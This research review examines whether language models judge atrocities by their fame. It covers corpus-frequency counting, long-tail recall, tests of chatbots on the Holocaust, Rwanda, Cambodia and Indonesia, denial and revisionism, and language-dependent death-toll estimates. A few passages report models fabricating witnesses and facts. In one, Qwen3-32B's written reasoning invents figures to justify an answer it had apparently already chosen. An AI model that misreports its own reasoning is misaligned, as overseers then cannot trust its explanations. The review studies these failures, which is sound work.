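The suffix array stores the starting position of each suffix in sorted order: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same letters next to each other. To count the letter "a", the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it. These are the first and fourth in the list, so the count is four. The same method works for a phrase in a corpus. Each step of the search halves the part of the list that could contain the answer, so finding one end of the matching block among a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

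Infini-gram's index needs seven bytes of storage per token, two for the token and five for the pointer to its position. But with it, Liu and colleagues could count a phrase in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index can also retrieve the documents that contain the phrase.

Anyone can query the public version of infini-gram. Its *API Endpoint* documentation gives the example of "University of Washington", which appears 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, or about 1.7 times per million tokens. The rate is more useful than the raw count for comparing corpora of different sizes. The public indexes also cover Dolma and the training text of several OLMo 2 models. No published study appears to report a count for either the Rwandan or the Indonesian killings.

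Infini-gram searches for exact tokens, so each variant of a term needs its own query. "Genocide" and "genocide" are different tokens, and so are a hyphen and the longer dash that many editors put in "1965–66". Infini-gram also matches only whole tokens, so a search for "tutsi" may miss the Kinyarwanda word "Abatutsi". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index of the text's raw bytes that can find a string inside a longer word.

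An ambiguous name can sometimes stay in the list if the search also requires a second term nearby, such as "Indonesia" within 100 tokens of "1965 tragedy". But if either term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the count from a random subset of documents. For very common words, the estimate can be zero even when the words do appear together.

### Double counts and logarithms

Adding up the counts for an event's different names can count one mention twice. The phrase "the Rwandan genocide against the Tutsi" contains both "Rwandan genocide" and "genocide against the Tutsi", so a researcher would add the counts for those two names and subtract the count for the longer phrase. When one name contains another, as "1994 Rwandan genocide" contains "Rwandan genocide", the count for the shorter name already includes mentions of the longer one.

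The last step is a logarithm:

F = log(1 + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ − overlaps)

Each *n* is the count for one name. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so adding 1 allows an event with no mentions to have a value of zero. The logarithm keeps a handful of very famous events from dominating any analysis, because mentions are spread very unevenly across names. He and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the English named entities they took from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, appeared fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, while about 5 per cent appeared more than 100,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 mentions to 1,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to a million. This is a reasonable assumption about how exposure works.

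Entity linking avoids some of these difficulties. A program uses the surrounding words to decide which Wikipedia entry a phrase refers to, so it can tell a Rwandan "1994 genocide" from another use of "genocide". This takes far more computing. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) linked 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. At that rate, the 27 terabytes of the latest OLMo corpus would take around nine months. Nishida and colleagues linked only a random tenth of the documents in their OLMo corpus.

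Even a complete list of names misses sentences that refer to an event only as "the massacres" or "it". *LMEnt* (2025) tracked these references in a smaller corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, using a program that matches words to the earlier names they refer to. The program found 151 million of about 400 million mentions, some of which the other methods also found. A long book about one massacre may use the event's full name only a few times, so counting names gives too little weight to long accounts relative to brief mentions.

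### Frequency and judgments of popularity

The published study closest to the question of fame and severity is *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, by Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026). They used infini-gram to index all 7.4 trillion tokens of text on which the Allen Institute trained two models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. They then counted the remaining names and kept the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

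They compared corpus frequency with three other signals. The first was the number of views of each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text ends. For the second, they asked the models to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three answers. For the third, they asked the models to choose the more popular of two entities. They asked about each pair three times, took the majority answer and ranked the entities with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength such that the stronger of a pair should win more often.

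The table gives the average rank correlation of each signal with corpus frequency. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Signal | All entities | 200 rarest of each type | 200 most frequent of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, separate scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
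| 32B model, separate scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The pairwise judgments followed frequency more closely than the separate scores did, and the larger model followed it more closely than the smaller one. If severity ratings behave the same way, fame would influence them more when a model rates harms together than when it rates them separately.

The figures in the first column look stronger than they are, because the sample contains only very frequent and very rare entities. A signal that ranked every frequent entity above every rare one, but ordered each group at random, would still have an expected correlation with frequency of 0.75. This is because in a list of *n* items, the gap between the groups accounts for about *n*²/16 of a total variance in rank of *n*²/12. A correlation of 0.795 is therefore only a little higher than a model could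 achieve by separating the two groups. The correlations within each group are a better measure of finer distinctions, and the highest among rare entities is only 0.308. Many atrocities probably fall between the two groups, where the study has no data.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with frequency than with Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations don't quite establish this, since each one compares a signal with frequency. They show that the 32B model's pairwise judgments correlate with frequency more strongly than pageviews do. To support their conclusion, the paper would also need to report the correlation between the judgments and pageviews.

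Mozafari and colleagues asked about popularity, not severity. How often people write about something is good evidence of its popularity, so a model that follows frequency here may be answering well. Following frequency would be a mistake if the question were which massacre was graver, and this study doesn't show whether a model would do that. The five types studied did not include events, which the researchers leave for future work.

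### What a raw count misses

A thousand mentions could come from a thousand independent accounts or from one news agency report on a thousand websites. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) indexes 1.36 billion news articles and keeps the duplicates so that researchers can study how stories spread. The archive starts in August 2016, so its coverage of the killings in Rwanda in 1994 and Indonesia in 1965 is all retrospective. Much of that coverage may be ceremonial. In *Remarks by the President of the UN General Assembly* on 7 April 2025, for example, Yang (2025) repeated the Rwandan genocide's official name and a toll of more than one million, well above the scholarly estimates. The UN General Assembly's *International Day of Reflection on the 1994 Genocide against the Tutsi* (2020) exists in six languages, so a single act of commemoration produced six texts.

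Models do not always learn much more from additional copies of a text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately Pythia models could continue passages from their training text in *Beyond Frequency*. Among passages that the largest model had already memorised, the average score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions went from 0 to 60. Reciting a passage is different from knowing about an event, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model learns as much from the hundredth copy of a report as from the first.

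Many mentions also give no information about the event. UN News' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024) names the Rwandan genocide only because diplomats had modelled the Srebrenica resolution on an earlier one about Rwanda. A politician who warns of "another Rwanda" may tell the audience nothing about 1994. Text can also refer to an event without naming it. In Chile in the early 1970s, graffiti threatened left-wing activists with the words "Jakarta is coming", a reference to the Indonesian killings that a search for the killings' names would miss.

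Statements that deny or distort a genocide also add to the counts, as do rebuttals of them. Some people claim that there was a "double genocide" in Rwanda, and Rwanda's representative mentioned the theory at the UN General Assembly in 2018 to reject it. A count of the phrase includes both uses without distinguishing them.

A researcher could check what a count contains by using infini-gram to retrieve the documents behind it, reading a random sample of 200 for each event, and classifying them as substantive accounts, passing mentions, denials or false matches. A sample of that size estimates each category's share to within about seven percentage points. Multiplying the raw count by the share of substantive accounts then estimates how many there are, which is a better measure of how much the model could have learned about the event.

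The count also has to cover the text the model was trained on. Developers usually filter web pages for language, quality and offensive content, and filtering for offensive content could remove graphic testimony about an atrocity. Many developers also delete duplicates, but Lazzaroni and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing them across several years of web pages can make models worse. Two developers could therefore start with the same pages and get very different counts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* addresses this by counting the text used up to each saved stage of a model's training.

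Language may matter most for the Indonesian case. About 37 per cent of articles in the archive that Lazzaroni and colleagues indexed are in English. For Javanese, which many witnesses to the killings spoke, one language-recognition program found 8,035 articles and another found 49,112, out of more than 1.3 billion. A study by He and colleagues used an even narrower filter, keeping only names written in unaccented Latin letters, which would drop "génocide des Tutsi". An English count has some use because the models in question learn mostly from English, but it measures what English-language writers have said about Indonesia.

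### Frequency, pageviews and commemoration

Corpus frequency, Wikipedia pageviews and commemoration measure different things, though researchers often use them interchangeably. Pageviews measure how often people look an event up, and a new film about the event can raise them without adding much to the training text. Commemoration markers are yes-or-no records, such as whether an event has an official day.

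The three can change independently. When the General Assembly renamed its day of reflection, Rwanda's commemoration marker stayed the same, but the phrases in new documents changed. The markers can also mislead if they are too coarse. A researcher who recorded only whether Indonesia has a national monument to the events of 1965 would answer yes, because a monument in Jakarta honors the murdered officers, but it does not commemorate the victims of the mass killings that followed.

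Other substitutes for frequency are weaker. He et al. found a correlation of only 0.291, on a logarithmic scale, between how often entities appear in Dolma and how often they appear in Wikidata. Wikipedia's lists of notable events by year and country are uneven. *TiEBe* (2025) found many times more events than average for the United States and the United Kingdom, and very few for most African countries.

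When a model's training text is not public, researchers have to use word frequencies from an open corpus instead, and there is some evidence that this works. He et al. tested OLMo2-13B on married couples in which one spouse appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma, an open corpus, and the other at most 1,000 times. The model recognised 33.7 per cent of the marriages when the question named the more frequently mentioned spouse first, but 14.6 per cent when it named the other spouse first. The same Dolma counts predicted the direction of the gap in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training text is not public. But for questions about which places border each other, the gap often disappeared or reversed in both of these models.

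## What models get right and wrong about famous and obscure atrocities

Corpus frequency could affect a severity rating by leaving a model with too few facts about an obscure harm. Researchers have measured how much models know about obscure subjects in general, and have checked models' answers about a few atrocities.

### Facts in the long tail

Language models learn poorly about the "long tail", the huge number of subjects that people rarely write about. Two conference papers from 2023 are the usual references for this. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions less accurately when fewer training documents bore on the answer. Retrieving relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question partly remedied this. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues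 found a similar weakness on less popular subjects, using Wikipedia pageviews to measure popularity.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) expresses the relationship as an S-shaped curve. In general form:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log N + c log F)))

Q is the quality of a model's recall, N is the model's size, F is how often the topic appears in training text, and a, b and c are constants that the researchers fit to data. At the bottom of the curve, models invent answers that follow a plausible template. In the middle, recall improves steadily as the model grows or the topic becomes more common. At the top, extra mentions barely improve recall.

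The gap in recall between a famous and an obscure event therefore depends on the model. Suppose the famous event scores 3 points higher inside the formula's inner brackets. If a small model scores 0 for the famous event and −3 for the obscure one, its recall is 0.50 and 0.05. A medium model with scores of 1.5 and −1.5 has recall of 0.82 and 0.18, a wider gap. A large model with scores of 4.5 and 1.5 has recall of 0.99 and 0.82, a much narrower gap. These numbers are invented, but they show why a result from a 2023 model may not hold for a 2026 model, and why the gap could grow or shrink in between. The formula explained about 60 per cent of the variation among 16 models. The researchers tested it on scholarly references, so its constants may differ for atrocities.

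Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured recall in more recent models. They asked each model to list all the facts it could about a subject as short statements. A second model compared the list with Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of listed statements that those sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that appear in the list. To study popularity, they grouped subjects by how many statements Wikidata holds about them and drew 200 from each group.

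| Model and measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

Popularity had a much larger effect on how much GPT-5.4 stated than on how often its statements were right. If atrocities follow the same pattern, the main problem with a model's account of an obscure massacre will be missing facts. Llama 4 Scout recalled so little about any subject that popularity hardly mattered.

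Part of this gradient may come from the prompt, which told models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones only 5 or 10. When Giordano and Razniewski varied those ranges in another experiment, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7 to 27.4 per cent, an increase about half the size of the popularity gap. The number of Wikidata statements is also a weak proxy for corpus frequency, since He and colleagues found a low correlation between mentions in Dolma and in Wikidata.

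A short list can also reflect reluctance to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low reasoning effort but for only 15 at high effort, and its recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent. Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and invent answers. When asked about 100 things that do not exist, GPT-5.4 produced 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 statements about 43.

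A single fact about an atrocity often has several documented versions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on obscure facts of this kind. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) recalled every version only 5.48 per cent of the time on average, while the best model with more than a trillion did so 52.38 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave more incomplete answers, because they partly answered many questions that small models failed entirely. For Indonesia, a model might recall only the 80,000 deaths that Sukarno's commission reported and miss the scholarly estimate of about half a million. Its answer would then come from a real source but be too low by a factor of about six.

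Models also depend on names. *ShadowBench* (2026) compared direct questions about people and things with questions that hid the name. The best models did well on direct questions even about niche subjects, but hiding the names of niche entertainment subjects cut performance by about 21 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models could therefore do worse on the Indonesian killings, which have no agreed name and which people often have to describe instead.

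*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* gives an example of a model inventing a disaster when the prompt didn't name the real one. The prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The researchers had in mind the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded, but the model wrote about a fictitious dam burst that killed hundreds.

### Wartime atrocities in Ukraine

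In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) tested chatbots' answers about the killing of Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine during the Second World War. They wrote 74 prompts and put each one to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which gave 666 responses. Two coders compared the responses with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts.

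The chapter appeared in April 2026, but its data come from September 2023. All three systems are out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence of how today's models perform. The pattern of errors may still be informative.

Even the best combination of application and language agreed with the baseline only about half the time. The applications did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where about 70 per cent of Bard's and ChatGPT's English responses were accurate. They did worse on specific episodes, mainly because of two lesser-known ones from 1941, the pogrom (mob violence against Jews) in Lviv and the massacre in Liubar. They were usually accurate about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where about 33,000 Jews were murdered in September 1941, although ChatGPT put the number killed at 30,000 to 60,000.

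The study comes closest to testing salience when it compares Babyn Yar with Lviv, because both cases involve killings of Jews in the same country and the same year. But the two also differ in how contested they are, since Ukrainian participation in the Lviv pogrom is politically charged. The contrast between general and specific questions is weaker evidence, because a question about how many people died in one town would probably be harder to answer than one about whether a group took part in the Holocaust, even if both events were equally famous.

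Accuracy depended heavily on the language of the question. Responses about atrocities against Ukrainians were the least accurate, and ChatGPT got none of these questions fully right in Ukrainian, though responses to the same questions were substantially more accurate in other languages. An event's fame can't explain why accuracy differs between translations of the same question. Bard's responses in Russian were almost twice as likely to be inaccurate as its responses in Ukrainian or English.

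Bard's answers to more than half of the prompts also contained fabrications, from wrong dates to quotations from witnesses who never existed. The researchers asked each question only once per application and language, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### Moralising statements

The coders also recorded whether a response moralised. They counted words of condemnation such as "horrific", statements that people must remember the event, and phrases such as "dark chapter in history". Some of these come close to a severity rating, such as Bing Chat's description of one atrocity as "one of the most horrible crimes in human history".

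Makhortykh and colleagues did not find that models reserved moralising statements for famous atrocities, a pattern that would have hinted at a salience effect. Bard and Bing Chat were particularly unlikely to moralise when answering general questions about the Holocaust, the most famous subject in the study. Bard moralised in over 80 per cent of its English responses about specific atrocities against Poles, but only about a quarter as often when the same prompts were in Russian. Bing Chat moralised in more than 60 per cent of its Ukrainian responses about atrocities against Ukrainians and in none of its English ones. ChatGPT was steadier, at 40 to 50 per cent for most topics, but it moralised in every English response about atrocities against Ukrainians.

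A reader could therefore find one atrocity condemned and another described neutrally for reasons unrelated to their severity or fame. Training text can't fully explain such differences in tone. Bing Chat and ChatGPT both ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT, yet ChatGPT moralised in more than half of its English and Russian responses and Bing Chat in only 20 to 25 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model version and each company's later changes had a strong effect. This is a reason for anyone testing severity ratings to ask for a number instead of inferring severity from a response's tone.

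### Denial and contested history

In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on four atrocities: the Holodomor, the Holocaust, the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda, and the Khmer Rouge's mass killings in Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. They wrote nine yes-or-no questions about each atrocity, based on themes in denialist narratives, such as whether Western countries invented the Holodomor. In November 2024 they put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B, in English and one other relevant language.

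The models gave 37 wrong answers out of 370, and 20 of the 37 were about Cambodia. The researchers conclude that models are less reliable on underrepresented atrocities. But their descriptions of the individual errors allow a breakdown by language, which gives a different picture:

| Atrocity | Wrong answers in English | Wrong answers in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 1 of 45 | 1 of 45 (Ukrainian) |
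| Holocaust | 2 of 45 | 3 of 45 (German) |
| Rwanda | 5 of 45 | 5 of 45 (French) |
| Cambodia | 2 of 45 | 18 of 55 (Khmer) |

In English, the models did as well on Cambodia as on the Holocaust. Nearly all the Cambodian errors came from the Khmer prompts, and only about 0.12 per cent of web content is in Khmer. Mixtral could barely handle the language, and sometimes left the answer blank or replied with unrelated words such as "Angkor Wat". When Ulloa and colleagues repeated the test four months later, eight wrong answers had become right, and six of those were Mixtral's answers in Khmer. The errors therefore reflect how well the models handle Khmer more than how well known the Cambodian killings are.

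The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the errors either. Ukrainian makes up only 0.44 per cent of web content, yet the models made only one error in it. Some of the Khmer errors suggest that disputes about the history also mattered. Several answers blamed Vietnam for the killings or presented the Khmer Rouge leaders as patriots, claims that circulate in Cambodian politics. When a language has little text and some of it repeats such claims, a model has less text to learn from that contradicts them.

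In English, the models made the most errors on Rwanda because of one difficult question. Four of the five wrongly said that the international tribunal convicted Théoneste Bagosora, whom many consider the mastermind, of conspiracy to commit genocide. It convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy. In a small test, models can score worse on a famous atrocity than on an obscure one because the questions about it are harder.

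The HistoricalMisinfo dataset from *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* covers far more events, with 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each has a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or political movement has promoted. The researchers turned every event into 11 kinds of request, including a textbook passage, a fact check and a social media post, and gave them to five medium-sized models. Three other models then judged which account each response was closer to, with the majority deciding.

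The share of responses that did not match the factual account ranged from 10.6 per cent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in between. Few responses endorsed the revisionist account outright. Omission and euphemism were more common. They made up 54.5 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual responses, or about 6 per cent of all its responses.

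At first glance, the results by country suggest that models do worse on obscure history. Non-factual rates were 11.4 per cent for Germany and 12.2 per cent for Russia, two countries whose twentieth-century crimes are heavily documented. The rates for Iran, Estonia, Guinea and Croatia were all above 35 per cent. An older test, reported in PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge*, showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46 per cent, and models did worst outside well-documented regions such as North America and Western Europe.

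Seven countries supply 84.2 per cent of the events in HistoricalMisinfo. The other 38 countries and regions average about two events each, and Iran has only one. The United Kingdom had a rate of 22.7 per cent, although English-language sources cover its history extensively. The researchers didn't measure how famous each event was. They chose every event because someone disputes it, so the dataset is better suited to studying contestation than fame. Since the dataset is public, someone could add a corpus count for each event and check whether models get the rarer ones wrong more often.

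Models' commemorative speeches, museum labels, debate arguments and social media posts were the least factual, while their fact checks and textbook passages were among the most factual. When prompts explicitly asked for the revisionist account, non-factual rates rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent.

Some newer models still have trouble with disputed atrocities. Kryshtal (2026), in *Do AI models amplify conflict and deny atrocities?*, tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI on 90 scenarios. Failure rates ranged from 6 to 47 per cent. Five of the nine configurations failed at least 80 per cent of the time on prompts for "balance" in cases where courts had already assigned responsibility. The range suggests that the choice of model still matters a great deal, though we can't tell from it whether models do worse on obscure atrocities.

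### Death tolls in the attacker's language

A model's death toll estimates are easier to check than its interpretations. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They drew the strikes at random from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a database of violent events, and gave the model each strike's date and location. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the targeted group's language.

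The estimates were 34 ± 11 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The researchers calculated the difference as:

D = (1/n) Σ (Tᵢ − Aᵢ) / (½(Tᵢ + Aᵢ))

For strike *i*, T is the average estimate in the targeted group's language, A is the average estimate in the attacker's language, and *n* is the number of strikes with an estimate in both. The formula divides by the midpoint of the two estimates, so a difference of 34 per cent means the lower estimate is about 29 per cent below the higher one. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave 10 deaths in Arabic, the matching Hebrew figure would be about 7.1.

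Because the questions in both languages are about the same strike, differences in severity can't explain the gap. The number of speakers can't explain it either, since Arabic has many more than Hebrew, while Kurdish has many fewer than Turkish. Steinert and Kazenwadel argue that people write more about deadly strikes in the language of the group that suffered them. If so, the gap is partly a salience effect within each language, since a strike that is well known in Arabic may be obscure in Hebrew. But changing the language also changes how well the model processes the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate salience.

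GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny in the attacker's language that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event. The researchers counted 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50 per cent. Many of the Turkish answers to questions about Kurds killed by Turkey described 13 dead Turks in a cave. That was a separate event in February 2021, when, according to Turkey, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) executed 13 captives.

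GPT-3.5 is now obsolete. The researchers repeated a small part of the test on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, and found the same pattern, although GPT-4 gave fewer evasive answers and fewer exact numbers. No one appears to have published a repeat on newer models.

### How obscurity can inflate a toll

A model can give too high a toll for an event it knows little about, as Steinert and Kazenwadel found for the Israeli strikes. They compared GPT-3.5's Arabic estimates with the tolls in Arabic news reports from the day of each strike and the three days after it. The model's estimates were significantly higher. The news reports agreed with the UCDP figures, so exaggerated reporting in the Arabic press was probably not the cause.

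The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 could not match a particular strike to its toll and instead used a number from a better-known attack or a running total for a whole campaign. That number would usually be too high, because attacks that kill more people get more coverage. The researchers did not observe this happening inside the model, but the Turkish answers about the cave show that it mixed up events.

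The reference figures also have weaknesses. The coding table in *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) shows that about 76 per cent of UCDP events rest on a single estimate from a trusted source. UCDP relies largely on international news, which may draw on the same local reports as the Arabic press. Agreement between UCDP and the Arabic press is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts.

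A simple formula shows how borrowing a toll affects an estimate. Let *s* be the chance that the model substitutes the toll of a better-known event:

Expected estimate = (1 − s) × the event's own toll + s × the better-known event's toll

If an airstrike killed 4 people, a better-known one nearby killed 50, and a model has a 20 per cent chance of substituting the second toll for the first, its expected estimate for the first airstrike is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 13.2, more than three times the true toll. If an obscure massacre killed 5,000 people and a famous one in the same region killed 500, the same chance of substitution lowers the expected estimate for the obscure massacre to 4,100.

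Models can therefore overestimate or underestimate the death toll of an obscure event, depending on which other event they confuse it with. The Israeli strikes were mostly small, so a model could easily overestimate their tolls. An atrocity on the scale of the Indonesian killings is more likely to be underestimated, because few events that a model could confuse it with killed more people. A prompt about the "Indonesian genocide" might produce a figure for East Timor, and one about the killings of 1965 might produce a count of only the seven murdered officers. A study that only averaged the errors could find no bias, because overestimates for some obscure events would cancel underestimates for others. Researchers should also compare the size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

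Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which should help with obscure events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six regional services. The best scored above 90 per cent on multiple-choice questions. But a widely repeated number can still displace a local one. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant mariners. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the more common figure of 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10.

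For some conflicts, a search may not find the local figure. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that GDELT, a large database of world news, contains very little conflict reporting in Bambara, Hausa, Tigrinya or Burmese.

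## How familiarity sways comparisons when the model knows the facts

A web search can supply a missing death toll, but a model that has the right figures can still compare them wrongly. It may give roughly correct lengths for two rivers when asked about each, then say the more famous one is longer when it is shorter. Researchers have studied this effect, the popularity heuristic, with rivers, countries and quiz questions, where there is a clear right answer, but apparently not with atrocities.

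### Comparing rivers, cities and mountains

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of items on ten attributes, including river length, mountain height, the populations of cities and countries, stadium capacity and the heat of chilli peppers. They asked each model about each pair twelve times, using three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. They also asked for each item's figure separately to find out what the model knew.

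Ranking the pairs by the figures the models gave was correct much more often than asking the models to compare the items directly. The smallest models barely beat chance at direct comparison. Lack of knowledge can't explain the errors, because Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave figures that produced better rankings than those of much bigger models, yet the bigger models were better at direct comparison. The test slightly overstates what the models know, because when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth.

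Lehmann and colleagues then looked at three cues that a model might use instead of the figures. Popularity was how often people had viewed pages about each item. Order was which name came first. Co-occurrence was how closely an item's name is associated with words such as "longest" or "tallest" in ordinary text.

These cues often match the correct answer and each other. Mount Everest is the tallest mountain and one of the most famous, and its name often appears near the word "tallest", so a model that answers "Everest" could be relying on any of these cues or on the actual height. The researchers therefore recorded whether popularity, order, co-occurrence and the model's own figures each pointed to the larger item. They kept the same number of questions from each of the 16 possible combinations, so popularity had no relationship with the other three in the resulting sample.

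They measured the effect of each cue with a risk ratio. For popularity it is:

Risk ratio = P(correct | the larger item is more popular) / P(correct | the larger item is less popular)

A ratio of 1 would mean that popularity made no difference.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Order | Largest of the three cues in every model, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
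| The model's own figures | About 1.5 in the largest models |

With a popularity ratio of 1.2, a model that is correct 60 per cent of the time when the wrong item is more famous is correct 72 per cent of the time when the right item is more famous. The effect is modest, but it appeared in models of every size. The order effect is larger, so when a small model compares Rwanda with Indonesia, its answer may depend on which country the question names first.

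Balancing the sample controls only for the four factors the researchers measured. They calculate that a hidden factor associated with both the cue and correctness, at risk ratios of about 1.1 to 1.6, could account for the popularity and co-occurrence effects. One candidate is the size of the gap between the two items. If very large things tend to be famous, then pairs in which the more famous item is the correct answer will tend to have wider gaps, which are easier to judge.

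### Why larger models and written reasoning do better

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices from the three cues alone. The cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own figures did, but the reverse was true for larger models.

To see when a model used its figures, the researchers looked at questions on which the figures and the cues disagreed. In the largest models, the gap between the model's two figures was on average 0.79 standard deviations wider when its answer matched the figures than when it matched the cues. In models with about a billion parameters, the difference was only 0.04. Larger models also relied more on the cues when their figures were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. This is sensible, since rough knowledge is enough to compare a very long river with a very short one, but not two of similar length.

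Accuracy also rose by 5 to 9 percentage points when the researchers let three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning, in up to 1,024 tokens, before answering. The effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence became negligible in the 8B and 32B versions, but the popularity effect stayed about the same in the 1.7B version. Accuracy probably improved because a model that writes the figures down is more likely to use them.

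The written reasoning was often a poor account of how the model reached its answer, though. Some models appeared to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. For example, Qwen3-32B had to say whether Mount Davis or Grand Colombier was lower. When asked for the heights directly, it had put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. In its reasoning it gave 1,482 metres for Mount Davis and 1,547 for Grand Colombier, and chose Mount Davis. The answer was right, but Mount Davis is 979 metres high, and the model's earlier figures would have led to the opposite answer.

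Small models can also have trouble with the comparison itself. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that simple classifiers, trained on the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they read numbers, identified the larger of two numbers considerably more often than the models did when asked. Further training that improved the internal comparison also improved the models' answers. So putting two accurate death tolls in the prompt may not be enough for a small model to compare them correctly.

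Most current chatbots are far larger than these models, and many reason before they answer, so popularity probably affects their answers to simple numerical questions less. But the gravity of an atrocity isn't a single figure that a chatbot can write down and compare, and Lehmann and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to non-numerical attributes.

### How the preference arises in training

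Lehmann and colleagues tested finished models and measured popularity by pageviews. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* follows models through training and counts how often each entity appears in the training text. France appears about 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil's area is about 15 times as large. A model that answers "France" when asked which of France and Brazil is larger may be choosing the more frequent name, or may just be repeating the first name in the question.

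To separate these possibilities, the researchers saved copies of each model during training, tested every copy with the names in both orders, and fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

log-odds of choosing item 1 = a + b log(count₁ / count₂) + c log(value₁ / value₂)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing item 1 to the probability of choosing item 2. Each count is how often an item had been mentioned up to that point in training, and each value is its true area, birth year or other quantity. The constant *a* captures any preference for the first or last name. The researchers then removed one term at a time. If the regression predicted the model's choices much less accurately without frequency, for example, they took this as a sign that frequency was driving the choices at that stage.

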